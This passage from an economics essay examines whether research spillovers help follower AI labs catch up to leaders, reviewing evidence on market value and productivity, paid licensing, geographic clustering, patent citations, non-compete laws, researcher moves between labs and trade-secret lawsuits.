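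The 0.086 measures how much rivals' research lowers a firm's market value. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss comes from sales that go to the innovating firm instead, and half from lower prices.

On these numbers, about three-quarters of the private return comes from taking business from rivals, and 94 percent of the social return comes through other firms' output. Without business stealing, the private return would be only 3.5 percent. The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that the estimates are causal, so the exact shares are only a rough guide. Neither formula uses the effect of the technology pool on market value, so the uncertainty over whether that effect is 0.324 or 0.102 doesn't change these results. With the tax-credit estimates throughout, the social return would be about 70 percent and the private return 13 percent.

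A high social return is a good argument for subsidizing research, but it is weak evidence that followers catch up. The return sums small benefits to many firms, including some already ahead of the firm that did the research.

### What the estimates imply for AI labs

The leading AI labs are close in both technology and market, unlike most pairs of firms in these studies, so a rival's research enters both pools. If all other firms increased their research enough to enlarge both pools by 10 percent, Lucking and colleagues' ordinary estimates imply that a lab's market value would rise by about 2.3 percent. Their tax-credit estimates imply a rise of about 0.2 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero or a modest loss.

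Even this probably overstates how helpful a direct competitor's research is, because a firm usually has many more technological neighbors than direct competitors, which makes its technology pool larger than its rival pool. From 1981 to 2001, the median technology pool in the 2019 sample was about $41 billion and the median rival pool about $16 billion. If a firm had pools of these sizes and a competitor as close to it as Apple was to IBM (0.64 in technology and 0.65 in the market), a $1 billion increase in the competitor's research stock would raise the firm's technology pool by 1.6 percent and its rival pool by 4.2 percent.

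| Effect on the firm's market value | Ordinary estimates | Tax-credit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| From the technology pool | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| From the rival pool | −0.35% | −0.35% |
| Total | +0.15% | −0.2% |

So a breakthrough at one lab could easily lower the value of another, even if researchers at the second lab learned a lot from it.

AI labs also differ from the average firm in ways that could push the figures further down. The technology pool's benefit to productivity was 35 percent higher in manufacturing than elsewhere, and AI labs are not manufacturers. Among the high-tech industries Bloom and colleagues compared, rivalry effects were strongest for drug companies. Lucking and colleagues link this to "me-too" drugs, which are close substitutes for existing products. Many customers can easily switch between AI models, so rivalry between labs may be similarly strong. However, patents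 describe AI labs' knowledge so poorly that nobody knows how closeness between labs would compare with closeness between drug companies or chipmakers.

### Can a 2 to 3 percent effect offset a tenfold gap in compute?

Epoch AI cites its figure of 2 to 3 percent, for a 10 percent rise in other firms' research, as a reason to doubt that spillovers can make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it grants that the two are not directly comparable. It describes its source only as "one paper", probably the 2018 or 2019 version of the study by Lucking and colleagues. That study's main estimate is 3.2 percent, and its estimates for separate periods range from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. The 2013 study's estimate of 3.8 percent is above Epoch AI's range.

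Epoch AI may well be right that spillovers are too weak to close the gap, but this estimate does little to support it.

One problem with the argument is that it compares a 10 percent change with a tenfold one. If the elasticity of 0.324 held at any scale, a technology pool ten times as large would be associated with a market value 2.1 times as high. With the tax-credit estimate of 0.102, the market value would be 1.3 times as high. Neither figure is reliable, because the regression estimates come from much smaller differences in how fast firms' pools grew.

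A firm's own research would also fail Epoch AI's test. In the 2019 study, the elasticity of market value with respect to a firm's own research, relative to its other assets, is also 0.324. If 3 percent is too little to matter when it comes from other firms' research, it is also too little when it comes from the firm's own. Yet few people would conclude that a lab gains nothing by doing ten times more research. The tax-credit estimates support Epoch AI's argument better, since own research then has about three times the effect of the technology pool.

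The larger problem is that market value doesn't measure capability. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does and matches its model. The leader cuts its prices to keep its customers, and the follower has to do the same. The gap in capability has closed, but neither firm is necessarily worth more than before. A follower's value can also rise without any gain in capability, if investors bid up its shares after a breakthrough elsewhere that it turns out to be unable to reproduce.

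The productivity estimates are closer to what we want to know, and they seem to favor followers. In the 2013 study, the elasticity for the technology pool (0.191) is more than four times the elasticity for a firm's own research (0.043). A firm with a tenth of another's research stock would produce only about 9 percent less with the same workers and equipment, and a technology pool 68 percent larger would make up the difference. With the 2019 estimates, a pool 16 percent larger would be enough.

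But a lab with a tenth of the compute is also short of equipment. Equipment is a separate variable in the regression, with an elasticity of 0.154 in the 2013 study and 0.130 in the 2019 study. If the follower has a tenth of both the research stock and the equipment, its technology pool would need to be about 11 times as large as the leader's to compensate on the 2013 estimates, or about 4 times on the 2019 estimates. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether compute counts as research, equipment or both. In practice it is both, because labs use the same kinds of chips to run experiments and to serve customers.

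Leaders also draw on the pool. Suppose the leader has a research stock of 10, the follower has 1, and the rest of the field has 20, all of it equally close to both. A firm's pool excludes its own research, so the follower's pool is 30 and the leader's is 21. With the 2013 elasticities, the follower's larger pool gives it a 7 percent productivity advantage, while the leader's larger research stock gives it a 10 percent advantage. The leader stays about 3 percent ahead, ignoring differences in equipment. Spillovers narrow the gap in this example because they help the follower more than the leader. They do so only because the follower's pool includes the leader's research.

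Without the rest of the field, the follower's pool is 10 and the leader's is 1, and the formula gives the absurd result that the follower is 40 percent more productive than the leader, simply because it has more research to copy. This happens because the regression gives every firm the same percentage benefit from its pool, however little research it does itself. It leaves out absorptive capacity, which would matter most for a lab with few chips. Average elasticities for hundreds of established firms can show that outside research is valuable, but they provide very little evidence about a follower with a tenth of the leader's resources.

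### Knowledge that firms pay for

The estimates may also not measure spillovers at all. Firms often pay for each other's technology by licensing patents, buying them, or sharing them in joint ventures. Two firms with similar technology are more likely to make such deals, so when one benefits from the other's research, it may have paid for that benefit. *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) examines this problem.

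They describe their approach in more detail in the slides of an earlier version, *Widgets and wodgets* (2018). They collected licences, patent sales, joint ventures and research alliances between listed North American firms from 1990 to 2014, and found more than 19,000 links in which one firm adopted another's technology. Their productivity regression included both the usual spillover pool and a second pool made up of the research stocks of all the firms whose technology a given firm had adopted. Like Bloom and colleagues, they used tax credits to deal with common shocks.

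In the 2018 version, both pools mattered. But Jaffe's closeness measure was correlated with deals between firms, so the usual spillover pool includes some paid transfers. Arqué-Castells and Spulber also examined what they considered the cleanest case of a spillover, research by firms that were distant from the receiving firm in the network of deals, and had difficulty finding any benefit from it. If that result is right, a good part of what economists have called spillovers may depend on a commercial relationship between the firms.

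Payment also changes who earns the return on research. In those preliminary results, which assume that buyer and seller split the gains equally, including payments in the model raised the private return for the firms that supplied the most technology from 10 to 16 percent. Their social return rose proportionally less, from 60 to 66 percent. The published study also finds a smaller gap between social and private returns than the usual method does. In a University of Groningen article about the study (2022), Arqué-Castells says that gains from trade in technology explain about 10 percent of the sampled firms' total revenue.

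Lucking and colleagues have a good reply for market value. If Alder paid Birch the full value of what it learned, the payment would cancel out the benefit and Alder's market value wouldn't change. Any rise in its value must therefore be a benefit it didn't pay for. They add that the same reasoning works for productivity if one measures output as value added, which subtracts licence payments.

But their productivity regression uses sales, which don't subtract those payments. So the reply works for the market-value estimate, which becomes weak once they use tax credits, but not fully for the productivity estimate, which is the stronger of the two.

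The distinction matters for AI labs because a seller can refuse. A chipmaker that gets a rival's designs through a cross-licensing deal offers something in return, but a lab far behind the frontier may have nothing to offer. If much of the measured benefit in other industries came through such deals, a follower that the leaders won't deal with would probably benefit less than the estimates suggest, unless it can get the knowledge another way.

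## Evidence on location and the case of the Bay Area

A lab that can't buy knowledge from its rivals may still learn some of it by working near them. People from different firms meet at lunch, parties and the school gate, and some of them talk about work. The knowledge they share this way is a spillover in the strict sense, because nobody pays for it.

Being near other labs can also make a lab more productive without teaching it anything about a rival's research. In a city full of AI researchers, a lab that loses an engineer can find a replacement quickly. Specialized suppliers, such as companies that collect training data or design data centers, set up close to their customers, and investors like to be near the firms they fund. Job moves are only partly spillovers, since a new hire brings knowledge but the hiring firm pays for part of it.

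Most studies of location measure the advantages of local funding, engineers and conversations together, so their results are hard to apply to followers. A distant lab can raise money abroad and train its own engineers, but it can't easily replace the conversations.

### Nearby research and productivity

Firms that work on similar technology often cluster in the same places, so a study that looks only at location can attribute technological spillovers to geography. *Spillovers in Space* (Lychagin, Pinkse and colleagues, 2014; final version in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, 2016) therefore tests three kinds of closeness at once. It covers 1,383 US manufacturers from 1980 to 2000 and gives each firm three spillover pools. Two are the technology pool and the rival pool from Bloom and colleagues' work, and the third weights other firms' research by how near their inventors are.

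Earlier researchers had mostly located firms by their headquarters. Lychagin and colleagues thought that inventors were more likely than executives to exchange useful ideas, so they took inventors' addresses from patents and sorted them into 2,070 counties. Motorola's inventors formed four clusters, in Illinois, Texas, Arizona and Florida, and only one cluster was near the company's headquarters. Across the sample, two-fifths of inventors were within 52 km of their firm's headquarters, but a fifth were more than 1,600 km away.

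To see how the geographic pool works, take Alder and Birch again, and suppose that the influence of research halves with every 200 km. All of Alder's inventors work in one county. Birch has 30 inventors in a county 200 km away and 40 in another 400 km away. Their geographic closeness is

(30 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.25) / √(30² + 40²) = 25 / 50 = 0.5

so if Birch has a research stock of $1 billion, it adds $500 million to Alder's geographic pool. If only research in the same county counted, Birch would add nothing.

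Lychagin and colleagues then related the three pools to total factor productivity, which is a firm's output relative to all the labor, equipment and materials it uses. The coefficients are elasticities, and a dagger again marks those not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Pool | Main estimate | Correcting for the firm's own research | Also letting shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|
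| Geographic | 0.835 | 0.420 | 0.381 |
| Technology | 0.654 | 0.196 | 0.322 |
| Rival | 0.123 | 0.082† | 0.085† |

Firms may do more research because they are already doing well, so the second column uses each firm's earlier research as an instrument for its current research. The third column also allows a good or bad year to affect the years after it. Both corrected versions have trouble with standard statistical checks, but the geographic pool matters in all three columns.

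The geographic pool also matters about as much as the technology pool. In the main estimates, a one-standard-deviation difference between firms in the geographic pool has an effect 8 percent larger than a one-standard-deviation difference in the technology pool. In the third column, the two effects are nearly equal.

The estimated effect of nearby research depends heavily on how one measures location. The geographic coefficient falls from 0.835 to 0.444 when firms' headquarters are used instead of their inventors' addresses, and to 0.202 when only research in the same county counts. Firms therefore seem to benefit from research in neighboring counties too, and studies that leave out that research will underestimate the effect.

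To illustrate the size of the effect, Lychagin and colleagues take a firm whose inventors all work in Los Angeles and imagine moving another firm's lab, which has a research stock of $500 million, progressively farther away.

| Location of the other lab | Gain in the Los Angeles firm's productivity |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.84% |
| San Diego | 0.43% |
| San Francisco | 0.13% |
| Seattle | 0.005% |

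With the lower estimate of 0.420, these gains would be half as large.

The example assumes that influence halves every 200 km. Lychagin and colleagues estimated this distance from data at 259 km for the whole period, 247 km for the 1980s and 254 km for the 1990s. They concluded that distance had not become less important despite the spread of computers and the internet. That conclusion is less certain than the similar figures suggest, because the margin of error on the 259 km estimate runs from roughly 50 to 460 km. The halving distance could have grown by 100 km between the two decades without their detecting it.

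An elasticity of 0.835 would mean that a firm becomes 78 percent more productive when the research around it doubles, which is hard to believe. Even the lower estimates imply a gain of about a third. One possible explanation is shocks shared by nearby firms, such as an aerospace boom in Los Angeles, because the regression has no term for a good year in a single region. Lychagin and colleagues treated other firms' research as unaffected by such shocks and didn't use tax credits to correct for them. When they added a measure of nearby firms' equipment, the geographic coefficient fell only to 0.718, and in another version with those firms' employment it fell to 0.762. Local growth in general therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the estimated effect.

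It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from knowledge. Lychagin and colleagues considered whether it might fade with distance because people farther apart have less contact or because industries cluster, which makes distant research less relevant. To choose between these explanations, they tested whether a larger pool of nearby research helps more when the pool of research on similar technology is also large. It didn't, and they took this as support for contact. But the test multiplies the two totals, so it can't show whether the nearby firms are the ones working on similar technology. A pool that counted only research both nearby and similar would have been more informative. Their idea of contact also includes better infrastructure and a region's pull on skilled workers, not only conversation.

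### Patents that cite their neighbors

Patent citations are more direct evidence of knowledge spillovers. A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, so we can check whether inventors cite their neighbors unusually often. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, found that citations to American patents came disproportionately from the same country, the same state and above all the same metropolitan area, and that this tendency faded slowly.

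Semiconductor firms would often cite Silicon Valley patents even if people there never talked to each other, because so many of these firms are there. Jaffe and colleagues therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the same earlier patent. If citing patents come from the cited patent's area more often than control patents do, industry clustering alone can't explain the difference.

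Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes were too broad. If a town specializes in a narrow kind of laser, its patents will cite each other, while a control patent drawn from lasers in general will probably come from somewhere else. The result looks like local learning but reflects only the town's specialty. When they matched patents by much finer classes, the effects for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, and only the effect for countries remained.

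In their 2005 reply, a comment on *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg objected to the small sample, among other things. Exact matches are rare, and Thompson and Fox-Kean's main result rested on only 2,122 control patents. In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2006), Thompson avoided the need for control patents by comparing inventors' citations with those added by examiners to the same patent. Examiners find citations by searching, not by knowing the people involved. Thompson, one of the two original critics, now found local spillovers: American inventors' citations were 25 percent more likely than examiners' citations to match the patent's state or metropolitan area.

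Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) settled much of the remaining argument in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* by repeating the strict matching on far more patents. They took American patents from four years and identified the patents that cited them over roughly the following decade. The table gives the share of citing patents and of strictly matched control patents that came from the same place as the original patent.

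| Year of original patents | Same metropolitan area: citing | Same metropolitan area: control | California patents, same state: citing | California patents, same state: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1% | 7.3% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| 1986 | 8.7% | 5.9% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 1996 | 11.9% | 8.1% | 32.2% | 22.9% |
| 2006 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 36.5% | 23.1% |

For the 1976 patents, 8.1 percent of citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, compared with 7.3 percent of controls, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Thompson and Fox-Kean were right about the period they studied, and the small sample did not cause their result. But a clear difference appeared for the 1986 patents and grew for later ones. Among 2006 patents in computers and communications, the shares were 12.8 percent for citing patents and 8.0 percent for controls.

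California is a large part of this story. The gap between its citing and control patents grew from under 4 percentage points to more than 13. Kwon and colleagues found that local citation also strengthened in the rest of the country, though less. (The figures for small states are erratic. In West Virginia, the citing share for 2006 patents was 61 percent and the control share 1 percent, so a few unusual firms must be behind it.)

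Kwon and colleagues found a strict control for only 43 percent of the patents that cited the 2006 group, yet they calculated the citing share from all of them. Patents with a strict match may come from more crowded fields, which may be more or less local than average. This could bias the comparison in either direction, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The broader matches, which cover nearly all the citing patents, show the same upward trend.

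Metropolitan borders are also a crude way to define a cluster. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* defines clusters by the locations of research labs, and its citation evidence again links clustering to spillovers.

Some evidence suggests that distance has become less important. Kwon and colleagues cite Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), who found from economics and finance articles that the local benefits of being at a top American university declined between 1970 and 2001. They also cite Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen (2011), who found that foreign inventors' lag behind domestic inventors in citing a patent had shrunk. As in economics, much AI research still appears in papers that anyone can read on the day of release, but the leading labs also keep a good deal to themselves.

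Citations trace only published knowledge. If inventors are more likely to use a neighbor's patent even though anyone can read it, being nearby presumably helps more with knowledge that nobody has written down. This is a guess, but it fits the argument by Azoulay and colleagues that much of the skill in training models is a craft.

### Inventors, chance meetings and non-compete agreements

Another approach is to follow individual inventors. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that ten cities held 70 percent of American inventors in computer science, and that inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field went on to produce more and better patents. The effect is modest. A cluster twice as large goes with about 5 percent more patents per inventor each year, which is far below what Lychagin and colleagues' elasticities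 would lead one to expect. (The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is another reason to distrust the higher numbers.)

People may move to a big cluster because their careers are already improving. Moretti therefore also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the cluster around inventors who stayed. Those who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography still became about a fifth less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. But they had lost suppliers and a lively job market as well as nearby inventors, so this case can't isolate the effect of knowledge spillovers either.

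In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), Atkin, Chen and Popov used smartphone location data to identify when employees of different Silicon Valley firms were in the same place at the same time, and compared these meetings with patent citations between the firms. Firms whose employees met more often cited each other more, and this also held for meetings that arose by chance. Chance meetings matter because two firms that already share an interest will arrange meetings and cite each other anyway. Of all the evidence on location, this comes closest to isolating the effect of conversation, and so to a knowledge spillover in the strict sense, though it measures citations and not better products.

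Knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs, which California makes unusually easy. A state law from 1872 voids almost all non-compete agreements. Employees still can't take trade secrets with them, but they are free to use their general skill and judgment at a competitor.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters in other states. Workers in California's other computer clusters moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements plays a part. But Californians outside the computer industry moved no more than other Americans, although the same law covers them. The law probably matters most in fields where a worker's knowledge is especially valuable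 to the next employer.

Michigan provides a better experiment because its legislators repealed a similar ban on non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. The drop was larger for people who specialized in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

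Shi's results on non-competes suggest that leaders may respond to frequent job moves by choosing research that only they can use, which would make some of what employees know less useful to a new employer.

Most of this movement also stays local. Lychagin and colleagues cite French evidence that about 75 percent of skilled workers who change jobs stay in the same region. So a law that makes it easy to leave one Bay Area lab mainly helps the other Bay Area labs. But they also cite Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), who found that inventors who move away keep passing knowledge to colleagues in the place they left. If so, a distant lab in Beijing or Paris could gain when one of its researchers leaves for San Francisco.

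### AI labs inside and outside the hub

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google is in Mountain View, about 50 km away. In Lychagin and colleagues' formula, the influence of research halves every 200 km, so research 50 km away counts 84 percent as much as research next door. Research in Seattle would count about 2 percent as much, and research in Beijing would count for almost nothing.

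The formula is based only on American counties, and it describes only the part of a spillover that depends on location. But if it is even roughly right, most of the local advantage disappears well within the United States, and an AI lab in Seattle gets hardly more of it than one in China.

Money and workers are also concentrated in the Bay Area. In 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion and Anthropic one of $13 billion, while Mistral, in Paris, announced one of €1.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI suspects that pay partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

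These figures show how strong the hub is, but they provide little evidence about spillovers. A Japanese company, SoftBank, led OpenAI's round and a Dutch one, ASML, led Mistral's, so large investors evidently don't need to be near the labs they fund. High salaries could mean that researchers are more productive among their peers, or just that the richest labs happen to be in the Bay Area.

Technological spillovers can reach a follower anywhere, but geographic spillovers mainly help the labs in the hub, including the leader. In the small model of a leader and a follower, with its original numbers, the follower starts 4 months behind. Suppose that local conversation adds 0.1 points a month to the speed of every lab in the hub.

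| Follower | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, without local conversation | 4 | 4 |
| In the hub | 4 | 3.6 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 4.5 |

The follower in the hub stays 4 points behind the leader because both gain equally, but its lag in time shrinks because the leader now covers those 4 points sooner. The distant follower falls further behind in both points and time, even though it still copies the same share of the gap each month. If the hub's followers learn more from local talk than the leader does, their gap in points will narrow too.

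Geographic spillovers may narrow the capability gaps among Bay Area labs while leaving labs elsewhere further behind. This is an inference from other industries, mostly manufacturing, and from periods before modern AI. Epoch AI suspects much the same but does not estimate the size of the effect.

There is good evidence against a strong version of the claim that being in the Bay Area helps labs catch up. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. It also developed methods that Epoch AI considers real innovations, including GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in Beijing, and its lag of two or three months makes a large disadvantage from distance unlikely. xAI was based in the Bay Area when it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, but Epoch AI thinks both were probably inefficient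 for their size, so being near the leaders didn't guarantee that xAI learned their best methods.

London and Paris are less clear-cut. Google DeepMind was in London before Google bought it and still is, but it can now get knowledge internally from its parent company in Mountain View. It may also lose less of its own knowledge. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-compete agreements of up to a year, which California law wouldn't allow. The founders of Mistral, in Paris, brought experience from earlier jobs at DeepMind and Meta, two of the richest labs.

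All these cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that a lab may need neighbors but not necessarily those in the Bay Area. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba as well as DeepSeek, Beijing has Moonshot, Zhipu AI and two of China's best universities, and London and Paris have hubs of their own. Most people also hear only about the distant labs that succeeded, and nobody knows how far ahead DeepSeek would be if it had spent the same years in San Francisco.

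The lags put a rough limit on how much location can matter. In the small model, with leakage at 10 percent of the gap each month, a follower that stays 3 months behind must be doing its own research at 70 percent of the leader's speed. The 30 percent shortfall is the combined effect of all its disadvantages, including having less compute and being far from the hub. For a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lack of compute probably explains much of that shortfall. If leakage were 20 percent, the shortfall could be as large as 60 percent, and location could matter more.

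## Surveys, job moves and publications as evidence of leakage

Share prices, productivity and patent citations show leakage only indirectly, so some economists have asked firms about it. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly rivals learned about their new products and processes. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year of its development.

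A firm that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied how much it costs and how long it takes to copy a product legally. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they picked 48 new products more or less at random from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. They compared the imitator's costs with the innovator's, from applied research through building the factory to the first marketing. On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as innovation and took 70 percent as long.

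Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what innovation cost. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that patents don't disclose, gained from long experience with related products.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how far behind an imitator ends up. Suppose an innovator takes 30 months from the start of its research to launch, and decides in month 6 to develop the product. A rival that needs 70 percent as long would take 21 months.

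| When the rival starts | Its starting month | Its launch month | Lag behind the innovator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months after the innovator's decision | 18 | 39 | 9 months |
| 18 months after the innovator's decision | 24 | 45 | 15 months |
| One year after launch, with full details | 42 | 63 | 33 months |

A rival that waits for the details is therefore a year behind before it begins to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two or three months behind the best public model. Either the details of AI models leak much faster than those of drugs and machines did, or followers are already working on the same ideas when the leader releases its model. In the second case, followers would need only a hint of what the leader is working on, or no leak at all.

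The savings that Mansfield and colleagues measured are also too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. At 65 percent of the cost, copying what OpenAI did with its roughly $5 billion of research compute in 2024 would take $3.25 billion, but a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's budget has only $500 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because an imitator saves nothing on factories and marketing, and the 65 percent includes both. If these made up half of the innovator's costs and the imitator paid for them in full, copying the rest would cost 30 percent as much:

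(0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30

The follower would still need $1.5 billion, three times its budget. Its $500 million budget would be enough only if it skipped nearly all the experiments and paid for little more than final training runs.

### How far to trust managers' answers

Managers are a better source on what their own projects cost than on what a rival knew and when, which they usually learn late, if at all. In the 1981 study, 34 of the 48 products already had an imitator, but for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what copying would cost. A firm may also count a rival as informed when the rival has picked up only the general idea.

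Citations suggest much slower leakage. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which uses citations to scientific papers, puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures don't contradict the managers, because a citation can come years after the leak. The firm first has to hear of the idea, do research that builds on it and publish the result. Putting knowledge to use can take longer still. According to Mansfield, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to start using important new techniques.

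The managers' dates are probably closer to when a follower could first start copying, and the citation dates closer to when the knowledge has become part of its own research. An AI lab can test an idea far faster than a steel company can install a new mill, so the second delay should be much shorter in AI.

Surveys can also help explain how information gets out. Von Hippel (1988) points out in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often can't find the specialized know-how they need in any publication. They have to develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask other specialists, and the people most likely to know are engineers at competing firms. If engineers trade information in these conversations, a lab with little to offer will learn less, which would favour followers already close to the frontier.

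### What firms gain by hiring AI workers

Employment records show where people have moved without relying on anyone's memory. Wang, Feng and Sun used them in *AI Spillover is Different* to estimate what firms gain by hiring AI workers from other firms. They searched job titles and descriptions in about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI skills, and identified some 1.2 million AI workers. They then matched these workers to 3,502 public companies, 2,189 of which had hired AI workers from other organizations.

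For each company, they calculated a pool based on where its recent AI hires came from. Suppose that in the past five years Alder has hired three AI workers from Birch, where 1 percent of employees work on AI, and one from a third firm, Cedar, where 5 percent do. Alder's pool is

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

The pool describes the kind of firm Alder hires from, and it would be the same if Alder had hired 300 people from Birch and 100 from Cedar. Wang and colleagues count AI workers separately, as one of the company's own inputs.

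The regression relates a company's sales to this pool and to the company's workers, equipment and materials. The elasticity is about 0.005, so a pool twice as large goes with about 0.35 percent more sales from the same inputs. Earlier studies of information technology (IT) workers found elasticities of 0.02 to 0.03, four to six times as large.

Yet Wang and colleagues describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from traditional IT, because they adjust for the number of workers. AI workers make up about 0.2 percent of the workforce in their data, compared with about 2 percent for IT workers in earlier research. Dividing each elasticity by the corresponding share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.5. AI hiring may therefore bring larger spillovers per worker, although the total was smaller during these years.

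Better-run companies may simply find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. The main regression compares companies within an industry, so unlike the stock-market studies it doesn't control for permanent differences between companies. Wang and colleagues tried two sets of instrumental variables, one based on how strictly the states workers came from enforce non-compete agreements. The estimated benefit stayed positive but grew, and they rely only on its direction. The evidence that hiring helps is reasonable, but the size of the benefit is doubtful.

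Hiring from "lean" firms, which do a lot of prototyping and controlled experiments, was associated with higher productivity, as was hiring from "flat" firms, which have few levels of management for their size. Once the regression included either trait, the general AI pool no longer had a detectable effect. Wang and colleagues think people at such firms become generalists, who learn how models, data and products fit together and can use that knowledge elsewhere. AI workers from these firms had held a wider range of duties, which supports this explanation.

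However, Wang and colleagues measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, of which there can be at most 12. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a startup with 60 employees and 4 levels scores 15. The score therefore depends far more on size than on hierarchy. When the regression included both traits, only flatness still mattered. The finding might mean that AI workers from large employers bring more with them, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion.

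AI workers from flat and lean firms also got larger pay rises when they moved, so the hiring companies paid for some of this benefit.

The study applies only loosely to the leading labs. Most of the companies in it were using AI to improve some other business, and their sales are weak evidence of whether a new hire could help train a better model. The idea about generalists still seems useful. If a big lab divides a training run among hundreds of specialists, a follower that hires one of them may learn only a small part of the method.

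### Researchers who move between labs

Anthropic is the clearest case of people taking frontier knowledge to a new company. It began in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) estimates that by mid-2023 Anthropic had used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute on its Claude 2 model, the third-largest total of any model known at the time and a fifth of the paper's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Knowledge from OpenAI presumably saved Anthropic a great deal of time, but Anthropic also bought an enormous amount of compute, so we can't tell from this case how a poorer lab with the same people would have done.

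In 2025 Meta tried to advance its AI work by hiring researchers with the huge pay offers described earlier. That October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues take the cuts as a sign that having top researchers doesn't by itself give a company their abilities. This is plausible, but the layoffs are weak evidence for it, because a company may cut one group while it builds up another.

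Job moves can also strengthen the leaders. In the hiring data, the public companies that took in the most AI workers in 2023 included Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Alphabet, all of them rich. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), so even one of the world's richest companies can lose staff to a leading lab.

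A job move differs from a paper because the old employer loses the researcher's future work. Suppose ten researchers leave a follower that has 100 for a leader that has 1,000. If each lab's speed were proportional to its staff, the follower would lose 10 percent of its speed and the leader would gain 1 percent. In the small model of a leader and a follower, the lag would grow from 4 months to about 4.7. If ten researchers went the other way, the lag would shrink to about 3.3. These changes come from labour alone and don't include the effect of any secrets the researchers share. Real effects would probably be smaller, because a lab short of chips can't give every new researcher enough compute.

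Companies have sued over what they see as theft. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code related to its Grok chatbot. A federal judge dismissed one version of the case in February 2026 and permanently dismissed the next in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to take secrets, or that the engineer revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports the broader reason that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff.

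The ruling doesn't show how much OpenAI learned from the people it hired. A researcher's sense of which experiments to run could be more useful than a stolen file.

Apple and OpenAI are in an ongoing dispute over consumer devices, not AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that former employees had taken secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of getting OpenAI's device plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. Each company denies the other's claims. Apple also says that OpenAI is under an order to stop using its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). If both companies' allegations are true, information leaked in both directions between them within a few years.

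### What labs publish and what they keep back

Much of what the leading labs know came from public papers. Cottier and colleagues traced the methods behind the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. They took a list of methods from a survey, found the first paper to describe each one, and checked which of the ten models used it. The models used methods from Google, such as the transformer, most often. They used OpenAI's methods, which included training models to follow instructions, about a third as often.

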